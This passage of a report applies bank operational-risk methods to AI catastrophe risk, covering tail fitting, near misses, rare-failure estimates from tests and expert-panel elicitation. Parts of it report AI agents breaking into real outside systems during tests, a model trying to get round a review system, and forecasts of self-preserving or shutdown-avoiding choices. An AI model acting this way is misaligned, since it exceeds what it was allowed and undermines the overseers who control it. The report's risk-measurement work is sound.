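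The typical loss is almost the same in all three columns, but the 99.9th percentile differs by a factor of 35. Someone looking through a year's incidents could hardly tell which column they came from, and five years of records wouldn't be enough either. The standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n for n losses above the threshold. If five years produce 100 such losses and the true ξ is 1.0, the standard error is 0.2, so an estimate of 0.8 or 1.2 would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 1,600 losses, or eighty years of records at the same rate.

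The bottom two rows instead give the probability of a stated harm. At $1 billion, the property threshold in California's SB 53, the three estimates differ by a factor of about eight, which is a lot, but a regulator could still work with "between 1% and 9%". At $100 billion, they differ by a factor of about sixty. The method becomes less reliable the further the stated harm lies beyond the recorded losses, so it is least reliable for the events people fear most. The choice of percentile matters for the same reason. Moving from the 99.9th percentile to the 99.7th would cut the middle figure from $40 billion to $13 billion, and Jobst argued that for banks such a change would reduce the uncertainty by even more than it reduced the estimate.

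The approximation is a minor source of error. It ignores the year's other losses, which average about $220 million at ξ = 0.8. Including them would raise the answer by roughly 3%.

ξ matters more over longer periods. Böcker and Klüppelberg show that the percentile for t years is about t^ξ times the one-year figure. The ten-year percentile is therefore about 6 times the one-year figure at ξ = 0.8 and 16 times at ξ = 1.2, compared with about 3 times under the square-root rule that banks commonly use for market risk.

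An infinite mean causes another problem, which *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk*, by Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, examines closely. If one cell of the grid has an infinite mean, so does the sum of all the cells, and an insurer can't base a premium on the expected loss. An infinite mean can't be right for deaths, because a catastrophe can't kill more people than are alive. The true curve must bend downwards somewhere, but records of small incidents don't show where.

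### AI incidents and near misses

Outsiders learn about most AI incidents from the press, lawsuits and companies' own disclosures. Few of these reports include a loss in dollars. They are also a biased sample, because large losses are more likely than small ones to make the news. Suppose that the true ξ is 0.8 and that a loss ten times as large is 1.8 times as likely to reach the press. The chance that a loss is reported then grows as its size to the power 0.25, which reduces 1/ξ from 1.25 to 1.0. Fitting the reported losses would therefore give a ξ of 1.0, which would raise the 99.9th percentile in the example above from $6.9 billion to about $40 billion. Companies that hide their worst incidents would bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

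*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared incident database from public reports and policyholders' private data. It also recommends that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting system like NASA's for aviation. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and many of the co-authors work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in such data. Bank supervisors had to organise similar pooling of loss data before Moscadelli could estimate anything.

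Near misses are more common than disasters, and several occurred in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated that break-in the following month and found that about 700 agents had taken part.

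These incidents belong in the grid under loss of control inside the developer. Counting them requires a rule for what makes a single event. The 700 agents took part in one event, and under the banks' common-cause rule, Anthropic's four cases would also be one event if a single misconfiguration caused them all.

Deciding what severity to give these incidents is harder. If a developer enters only what an incident actually cost, such as staff time and repairs, the loss may fall below the recording threshold and be left out of the data. If the developer enters the worst damage the agents might have done, the estimate depends mostly on an invented number. For example, adding four invented losses of $1 billion to a hundred real ones with ξ = 0.8 would raise the fitted ξ to about 1.0.

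A better approach is to leave near misses out of the severity fit and use them to count how often the first steps towards a disaster occur. Experts then estimate the probability that such an event would have caused harm greater than h. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactor incidents, estimating the chance that each one would have led to core damage. If there are six break-ins a year, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage, the annual rate of such losses is 0.006. If the chance is one in 100, the rate is 0.06. The number of break-ins comes from records, and the probability is a judgement. But experts are judging a smaller question and have some evidence to use, such as which systems the agents reached and what stopped them.

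The 2026 break-ins happened in tests of hacking ability, where developers had asked the models to attack something. They can support an estimate of the rate of break-ins per hour of such testing, but not of the rate for agents doing ordinary tasks such as booking flights.

### Distributions borrowed from similar processes

When a bank had too few losses of its own, it could scale losses from other banks. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes something similar for AI, which is to borrow a distribution from a comparable process and adjust it. One version starts from the process before AI took it over and refits the curve as data on the AI system arrive. Another keeps the borrowed curve F for ordinary outcomes but adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure with a distribution G of its own, for example a generalized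 Pareto distribution:

F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) F(t) + ε G(t).

Perrier tries this on an imaginary delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and takes them to customers. When robots replace people in the warehouse, the average picking time falls from 10 units to 8, but there is a 2% chance of a very long delay. In one simulation, which treats the outcomes at each stage as continuous and correlated, the worst 5% of cases begin at a total of 43 units without AI and 31 with AI in all three stages. But the average within that 5% rises from 50 to 63. A bank-style percentile would show an improvement even though the worst outcomes are worse on average.

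Perrier invented all the parameters, and the heavy tail in the results comes from those assumptions. An assumed tail is also easy to get wrong. The component for extreme forecasting errors has a mean of about 3.7, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so most of the errors meant to be extreme are smaller than ordinary ones.

Borrowing makes most sense where AI takes over an existing job with known ways of failing. Records of power cuts are useful for estimating what a regional blackout costs, whatever the cause, but not how often AI will cause one. For a system that evades human control, there is no obvious process to borrow from.

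### Extrapolating from tests

Model outputs are one kind of data that developers can produce almost without limit. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request a thousand times may comply on the next attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most probable wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

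A model in public use may receive billions of queries a day, far more than anybody can test. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a team mostly at Anthropic used extreme value theory to bridge the gap. For each test query they measured p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They converted p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumed that the highest scores have an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case above. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is then a straight line:

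log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it. For example, to forecast the score of the most dangerous query among 100,000, they used the extended line to find the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed.

The team tested the extreme value method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous query were that close. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34%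 for the extreme value method. This is good evidence for fitting the tail separately. The team also got useful forecasts of power-seeking and self-preserving choices, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when it fails. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Their method predicted the worst cases among held-out queries, but these were rewordings of the same 309 requests.

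Later work has mostly found ways to measure p with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect the bad answers, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. They can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies models that have had extra training to suppress a fault, such as writing insecure code. It reverses the effect of the training until the fault becomes common, measures how the fault's rate changes, and extrapolates back. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for rates down to about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026)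 leaves the model unaltered and devotes more of the sampling to half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure.

These methods matter because a test with no failures doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra tried to get round a review system in 0.0% of samples. Zero failures in 2,000 trials, for instance, are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%. For a regulator, underestimating the rate is also worse than overestimating it by the same factor. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a scoring rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily.

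*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies p by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures, with separate figures for strict and broad definitions of failure. But these failures are pieces of text or actions, not losses. A fault that appears once in a billion queries will appear about 365 times a year in a model that receives a billion queries a day. If one such answer in 10,000 leads to serious harm, there are about 0.04 harmful events a year. Tests supply the failure rate, but the one-in-10,000 chance of harm depends on what people do with the answer and what obstacles they face. Test results therefore belong in the frequency half of the loss distribution approach and contain hardly any information about severity.

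### Do AI incidents meet the theory's conditions?

The threshold theorem and the Poisson count assume that next year's events will come from the same process as last year's. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, or about eightfold a year. They also report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. The worst incidents have also changed, from chatbots inventing refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Under the AMA, banks needed five years of data, but five years of AI incidents would mix systems that have little in common.

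Counting incidents per hour of agents' work adjusts for growth in use but not in ability. Adjusting for ability means letting λ, σ or even ξ depend on some measure of capability, and every extra parameter needs more data. Trout and colleagues doubt that actuarial models can keep up with these changes at all, and would base insurance prices partly on how systems perform in tests.

The assumption of independence also fails. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one fault can appear in thousands of businesses on the same day. Suppose it costs 1,000 of them $1 million each. If the database lists these losses as 1,000 events, the probability of such a year under a Poisson model with λ = 20 is practically zero. Grouping the losses by cause turns them into one event of $1 billion, which the model can represent, but leaves the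 analyst with far fewer events to fit. Faults that affect several cells at once need separate treatment when the cells are combined.

For catastrophes, the most important condition is that large losses arise in the same way as small ones. Scarrott and MacDonald note that extreme and ordinary events often have different causes, in which case the ordinary ones reveal little about the tail. Bankers met this problem within single cells. In *A mathematical resurgence of risk management*, Guégan and Hassani (2011) fitted a related distribution with the same tail index to estimates of the largest possible losses from risk managers at the French banking group BPCE. For the cell covering internal fraud in payments, ξ was 4.3. The implied 99.9th percentile was about €1.5 million trillion, thousands of times the world's annual output. Guégan and Hassani blame such results on cells that mix different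 kinds of incident. Dividing a cell sometimes helped, with ξ falling from 2.1 to 0.2 in one case, but in another it rose from 0.03 to 3.0.

The condition looks most plausible for failures of infrastructure that depends on AI. A faulty update that stops ten clinics can have the same cause as one that stops ten thousand and differ only in reach. Cyberattacks are the next most plausible case, since criminals use similar methods on small and large targets, though a state attacking a power grid may use different ones. The condition probably fails for weapons and loss of control. A chatbot's bad advice and a pandemic are different kinds of event, and an agent that ignores an instruction to stop may have little in common with one that plans to avoid shutdown. An analyst could reasonably fit a tail to infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, and use near-miss counts and expert judgement for weapons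 and loss of control, much as El-Gamal and colleagues left their outliers to scenario analysis.

### What years without a catastrophe can show

The absence of any catastrophe so far is also evidence, and the Poisson distribution shows how much. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate λ a year, the probability of none in T years is e^(−λT). The highest rate that remains compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

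λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T.

Five years without a catastrophe therefore only put an upper bound of about 0.6 a year on the rate, which corresponds to a 45% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year. The clean record alone can't rule out a danger that high, though hardly anyone believes it is so high. Lowering the bound to 0.001, the one-in-a-thousand standard used for banks, would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

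Counting in smaller units doesn't lower the bound for the whole industry. Five developers with five clean years each have 25 developer-years, which bounds the rate at 0.12 catastrophes per developer per year. Multiplying by five developers brings the industry's bound back to 0.6 per year. Similarly, a trillion harmless queries give a tiny bound for each query, but that bound still allows up to three expected catastrophes in the next trillion. If the systems become more capable each year, the early years count for less than the formula assumes.

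Böcker and Klüppelberg suggest using expert judgement where data are lacking. A risk manager estimates the most likely size of the largest single loss in the coming year, and the modeller multiplies it by a factor that depends only on the tail index, ξ, and the percentile. For the 99.9th percentile, the factor is 524 at ξ = 0.83, 2,000 at ξ = 1 and 15,496 at ξ = 1.25. Even if the manager's estimate is exactly right, the resulting figure for a one-in-a-thousand year could be wrong by a factor of thirty, because it depends on a tail index that the manager cannot observe.

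## Run the expert panel

Banks used scenario analysis to estimate losses missing from their records. Basel II did not prescribe a procedure for it, but banks commonly held workshops. An expert panel on AI does the same job with less data.

### A bank's scenario workshop

Practice varied between banks. A carefully run workshop on unauthorised trading, for example, would go through these stages:

1. Risk staff send everyone a briefing pack with the bank's own trading losses, cases at other banks and recent audit findings. Without one, people judge by whichever case comes to mind most easily.
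2. The group chooses a few scenarios and writes them down in enough detail that everybody is estimating the same thing. In one of them, a trader hides losing positions for six months and the market moves sharply before anyone notices.
3. Each participant privately writes down how often this would happen and what it would cost. A number spoken aloud pulls later answers towards it, which psychologists call anchoring, and the first person to speak is often the most senior.
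4. A moderator from outside the business line shows the group the spread of answers and asks the people at either end to explain theirs.
5. Participants give their final estimates, such as a loss above €100 million once in 40 years.
6. The independent risk function compares the result with recorded losses and other banks' experience, and can send it back.
7. Somebody records the estimates, the reasons and the disagreements, so that the supervisor and next year's participants can see why a figure changed.

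For an AI panel, the briefing pack would contain reports of incidents and near misses, test results and a description of the safeguards. The other stages could stay much as they are.

In the Basel Committee's 2008 data collection, 65 banks submitted 9,687 scenarios. Just over half gave one loss and one frequency for each scenario. Another 18 gave the loss at several percentiles, and 13 gave frequencies for several bands of loss. The typical bank used 115 scenarios, but the typical Japanese bank used 673 and the typical North American bank 71.

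Banks relied on these scenarios for nearly all their information about large losses. The typical bank had no recorded loss above €10 million, and scenarios made up 94% of its combined scenarios and recorded losses above that size. For losses above €1 million, the Committee could compare the scenarios with the records. At the typical bank using the AMA, the scenarios implied about 640 such losses a year for each trillion euros of gross income, and the records showed 816. At other banks, the scenarios implied 993 and the records showed 288. The Committee suggests that AMA banks had better-developed processes, and many of them had been through a supervisor's approval. But results varied widely within both groups, and a match at €1 million is little evidence about losses a hundred times larger.

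For those larger losses, the scenarios look too mild. The typical bank's once-in-a-thousand-years figure of €194 million was only 2.2 times its once-in-a-hundred-years figure of €88 million. That ratio corresponds to a tail index of about 0.34. With a tail index of 1, well within Moscadelli's range for bank losses, the thousand-year figure would be about ten times the hundred-year figure. The comparison is rough because both figures are medians across banks, and because a bank that lists single losses can't get a loss bigger than the largest on its list. Unauthorised trading was the most common internal fraud scenario, with estimates from €1 million to €1.2 billion. In January 2008, Société Générale announced that one trader's unauthorised positions had cost it €4.9 billion.

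### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how experts answer separately in writing and give their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Because the summary is anonymous, rank and reputation have less influence. Three rounds typically take three to four months. For NUREG-1150, a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts worked over several years. In Delphi, people may move towards the middle of the group merely because it is the middle, so agreement after three rounds isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy.

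The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter variant in which the experts do talk to each other. They make private estimates, discuss them with a facilitator and then privately estimate again. The analyst averages the second estimates. The discussion is meant to help the experts clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and they don't have to agree. Experts give four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Thinking about both extremes makes people less likely to anchor on their best guess and put too narrow a range around it.

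The analyst then stretches every expert's range to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 4%, with a range of 2% to 10% and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, which gives 1% to 13%. This method fails for rare events. A best guess of 0.1%, with a range of 0.01% to 1% and 50% confidence, would get a lower limit below zero. A panel on catastrophes should therefore stretch ranges on a logarithmic scale, which would make this last range roughly 0.002% to 6%.

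Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each one, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Over many questions, the true answers should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bands 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the expert's actual shares s₁ to s₄. With n questions, the mismatch is

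D = 2n × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, information, is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, which is 0.05 in this invented example with ten seed questions.

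| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch D | 1.5 | 6.2 | 15.0 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight | 77% | 23% | 0 |
| Estimated chance of the event | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |

The weighted estimate is 3.3%, compared with 1.7% if the three experts are weighted equally. Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but they miss the true value six times out of ten, the worst record of the three, so deferring to the most confident expert would have been a mistake.

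Ten seed questions are too few, though, because one answer can change the weights substantially. If one of B's misses had fallen inside the range, giving 1, 4, 3, 2, B's calibration would rise to 0.31 and B's weight to 48%. Seed questions also have to resemble the question the panel is meant to answer. Experts on an AI panel could be asked how many incidents of a certain kind companies reported last quarter, or how long testers needed to get past a new model's safeguards. An expert with a stake in the result could answer such questions well and still bias their estimate of the probability of a catastrophic failure.

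### Splitting a scenario into steps

Few people have any feeling for whether a catastrophe has a chance of 0.1% or 0.01%. Panels therefore break the path to harm into steps and ask for the probability of each one, given that the earlier steps have already happened. If every step is necessary, the probability of the whole path is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₁ and s₂) × …

In the earlier near-miss example, each break-in by an AI agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. A panel could estimate that chance by breaking it into three steps, as in this table of invented numbers.

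| Step | Estimate, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into an outside system | 6 times a year |
| Nobody stops it within a day | 20% |
| It reaches a system on which many others depend | 5% |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion | 10% |

Multiplying them gives the same 0.006 events a year as before, or about one every 170 years. Errors multiply too, so if the panel's estimate of each of the three percentages is half the true value, the true rate is eight times the estimated rate.

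Experts can easily overlook the word "given". An agent that escapes notice for a day is probably more capable than the average agent, so it's more likely to reach an important system. If the chance of reaching one is 5% for an average agent but 20% for one that has stayed hidden, an expert who answers for the average agent makes the result a quarter of what it should be. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that most current models assume the steps are independent, although AI abilities tend to rise together. They also warn against adding too many steps, because the number of possible pairwise correlations grows quickly, from ten with five quantities to forty-five with ten.

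The order of averaging also changes the estimate. Suppose a path has three steps, and one expert gives each step a probability of 10% while another gives each 50%. Multiplying each expert's probabilities gives 0.1% and 12.5% for the whole path, which average 6.3%. If the analyst averages each step first, the result is 30% cubed, or 2.7%. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) avoids averaging each step first by simulating one expert's complete set of answers at a time, which keeps a pessimistic expert's high estimates together.

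An estimate that covers only one route to a failure also leaves out the risk from other routes. If either of two independent routes can cause the failure, with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one occurs is a + b − ab. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought many current methods effectively produce lower bounds because they cover only some scenarios. A lower bound can still help a developer decide which safeguard to improve first, but a regulator can't use it to confirm that a risk is below a limit.

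Splitting a scenario into steps also lets different experts estimate different steps. For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls for biosecurity experts who can judge from test scores how much real help an attacker would get, weapons experts who can judge whether the scenario is realistic, and biodefence practitioners who know how well each barrier works. A biological panel has very few incident records to draw on, compared with the decades of records available to a cybersecurity panel.

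### From benchmark scores to probabilities

Developers publish many benchmark results, which are scores on standard sets of tasks, but these scores don't measure how likely harm is. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol to link benchmark scores to the probability of success at one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends tailored deceptive emails to employees of a large company, gets in, installs malware and steals data or money. The scenario is described by six quantities: the number of such groups, their attempts per year, three probabilities of success, and the damage per attack. The panel estimated only the second probability, that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware.

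For evidence, Murray and colleagues picked five of the 40 hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each exercise, the experts assumed it was the hardest one a language model could solve and estimated the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. They knew that professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%. The panel put it at 30–35% with the models available at the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

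Much of that last range came from a difference between two groups of experts. The researchers had split the panel to keep discussions manageable, and each group settled on its own argument. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that real malware work is messier than any exercise, and that few people know how to use a model well. If everyone had been in one group, the panel might have reported a much narrower range. A panel on catastrophic risks should therefore work in several separate groups and treat the difference between their estimates as part of the uncertainty.

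The published answers also show how much discussion and framing can change experts' estimates. For the easiest exercise, one expert's first estimate was 75%, which fell to 30% after five minutes of discussion. For the second exercise, the same expert's first estimate was 25.1%, just 0.1 percentage points above the baseline. There is no way to tell whether this was a considered opinion or the result of anchoring on the baseline. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Giving each expert the exercises in a random order would remove that pressure. Only seven of the twenty people invited answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two experts who had misread the question.

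The follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covers nine types of attack. Nine of the 43 experts approached worked through one type, ransomware against small companies. Each gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One expert apparently ignored the baseline without AI and gave a figure three times lower. A facilitator can catch such mistakes by checking each answer against the baseline before the second round.

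With thousands of estimates to make, the researchers also had a language model play five different cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In 2026, Lorenz and Fritz developed the idea with panels made up entirely of language models. They tested the panels by having them estimate the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks, where the results were already known. The estimates from the two leading models in their tests were within about five or six percentage points of the actual rates on average. When they withheld the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates on two of the three benchmarks became useless, so the models had been using real information.

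The main advantage of an artificial panel is speed. When the artificial panel disagreed with the human ransomware experts, Lorenz and Fritz traced part of the gap to an ambiguous question, reworded it and ran it again. Doing this with people would have taken months. But the artificial experts were overconfident. The ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. And this was for benchmark scores, which are much easier to predict than the harm a criminal does with the model. Artificial panels seem most useful for finding badly worded questions before the human experts see them.

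### The 2026 Delphi study

The largest recent panel answered much broader questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or rights.

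If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, both fell to 12%, and every risk stayed above 5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that these averages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts were specialists without a forecasting record, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The definition of catastrophe is also broad. Slow economic damage from inequality could pass $100 billion without any single event, so these figures can't go directly into a grid of events like the banks'. The scale's "severe" level also stops at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't fit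 any level.

A simple coherence check shows how hard the averages are to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The experts' answers don't imply that figure, and few of them would probably accept it. First, the categories overlap. An AI system that helps to make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two counts one disaster twice. Second, the risks have common causes. For example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI develops quickly and safeguards fail. In that case, each of the 18 catastrophes has a 50% chance, and otherwise none of them can happen. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only about 20%.

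Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the outcomes occurs, and they say the outcomes are probably correlated. Given only the average estimates, that probability could be anywhere from 21.5%, the highest single estimate, to 100%. A panel that needs this total should ask for it directly, show the experts what their separate answers would imply for it under different assumptions, and let them revise both the total and the separate answers.

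### Who writes the scenarios and who prices them

In bank workshops, the same people often chose the scenarios and quantified them. This made them prone to a well-known error, which is to find a story more believable as it gains detail, even though each added detail makes it less probable because more things have to happen. Someone who has spent a morning working out exactly how an AI agent could black out a region is a poor judge of how likely that is.

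*Dark Speculation* takes as its model an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, a scenario from the US terrorism insurance programme. That programme has different people write the scenario and estimate the losses. The US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes the scenario, and insurers calculate what they would have to pay, what other insurers would pay and how much would fall on the government (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). An outside statistical organisation collects the answers and passes them on in aggregate, without names. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The programme began these data calls in 2016 and has required all but the smallest insurers to take part since 2017. At least 90% of them respond. The whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million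 a year.

Carpenter and colleagues want the government to set up the same exercise for AI. They argue that insurers estimate losses for a living and have their own money at stake, which would restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency. Much of the insurers' skill should transfer, because a hospital blackout costs about the same whether a person or an AI system caused it.

However, the terrorism programme mainly collects estimates of the size of the loss, whereas *Dark Speculation* would have the underwriters estimate the probability as well. Its mathematical model supports keeping scenario writing independent of pricing. But eleven rounds of terrorism scenarios are no evidence that insurers can judge how often an AI system will escape its developer's control, so the panel needs people who understand the systems to make that judgement.

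Touzet and colleagues seem to disagree, since they want scenarios and estimates developed together. They worry that a story written without thought of measurement may contain nothing that anyone can estimate. Both aims are possible if the two teams share a template. The writers would have to break each story into steps with clear outcomes, and the estimators could send back any vague step. The writers would still attach no numbers, and the estimators would not rewrite the plot.

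### How accurate are the experts?

The best-known comparison of specialists and forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together experts on catastrophic risks and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of forecasting world events a year or so ahead. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%. Months of debate, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. In a follow-up, people worried about AI and sceptics spent eight weeks examining each other's reasons. The worried group finished at about 20% for an AI catastrophe on that scale and the sceptics at about 0.1%, both close to where they had started.

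By 2025 the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, could check the tournament's short-range predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did that July. Across all the questions that could be scored, neither group was clearly more accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones. The short-range record therefore doesn't show which group to believe about the long-range danger, but it suggests that both groups based their estimates on slower AI progress than has occurred.

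Some of the apparent disagreement between panels comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, far below their own panel's 10% to 20%, but the tournaments' definition required around 800 million deaths, not one million. If the probability falls to a third or a tenth with every tenfold increase in deaths, the two rates used earlier, then a 20% chance of a million deaths implies about a 0.8% or 0.025% chance of 800 million. Most of the tournament estimates lie between those two figures.

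It is hard to test whether skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to rare events. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1% chance to each of many unrelated events whose true chance is 1%. It would take about 300 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event happen. Even then, one event wouldn't prove the expert wrong, because if the true chance were 0.1%, at least one of the 300 events would still happen about a quarter of the time. Jackson and colleagues' workshop did not settle whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much an AI system helps with one technical step of an attack.

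This is another reason to split scenarios into steps. The chance that an intruding agent goes unnoticed for a day may be 20%, and forecasters can build a track record on such questions within a year or two. An analyst could use Cooke's scores to weight experts on those steps. Nobody has a track record on the last step, from a serious intrusion to mass harm, so equal weights and a wide published range are easier to defend there.

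## Combine the data with the panel's estimates

Incident records and an expert panel will often give different estimates. Basel II required banks to use both but gave no formula for combining them, so many banks improvised. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006) lists some of their shortcuts. One was to average two estimates with a weight that somebody picked, since the method doesn't determine which weight is right. If a bank's own records imply two events a year and other banks' records imply six, equal weights give four, while a 90% weight on its own records gives 2.4.

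A worse mistake was to add scenarios to the loss records as if they had happened. Suppose workshop participants expect a $20 million loss once in ten years, and the bank has five years of records. Adding one such loss to the records makes it appear to happen once in five years. *Scenario Analysis in the Measurement of Operational Risk Capital* (Dutta and Babbel, 2014) reports that attempts to feed scenarios directly into the models produced capital figures as high as 1,000 times the value of the firm.

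### The panel's view as a prior

Bayesian inference replaces the arbitrary weight with a rule. The analyst first expresses the panel's view of an unknown rate λ as a probability distribution, called the prior. The data then change it into a new distribution, the posterior:

posterior(λ) ∝ prior(λ) × P(data | λ).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The formula gives more weight to values of λ that make the observed record likely, and less to the others. Touzet and colleagues call this the natural framework for AI risk, because analysts can keep updating an estimate as new test results arrive.

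For counts of events, the arithmetic is simple if the prior is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over positive numbers. Give it a shape a and a rate b, measured in years, so that its mean is a/b events a year. If n events then occur in T years, and the count follows a Poisson distribution, the posterior is another gamma distribution with shape a + n and rate b + T. Its mean is

(a + n)/(b + T) = w × (n/T) + (1 − w) × (a/b), where w = T/(T + b).

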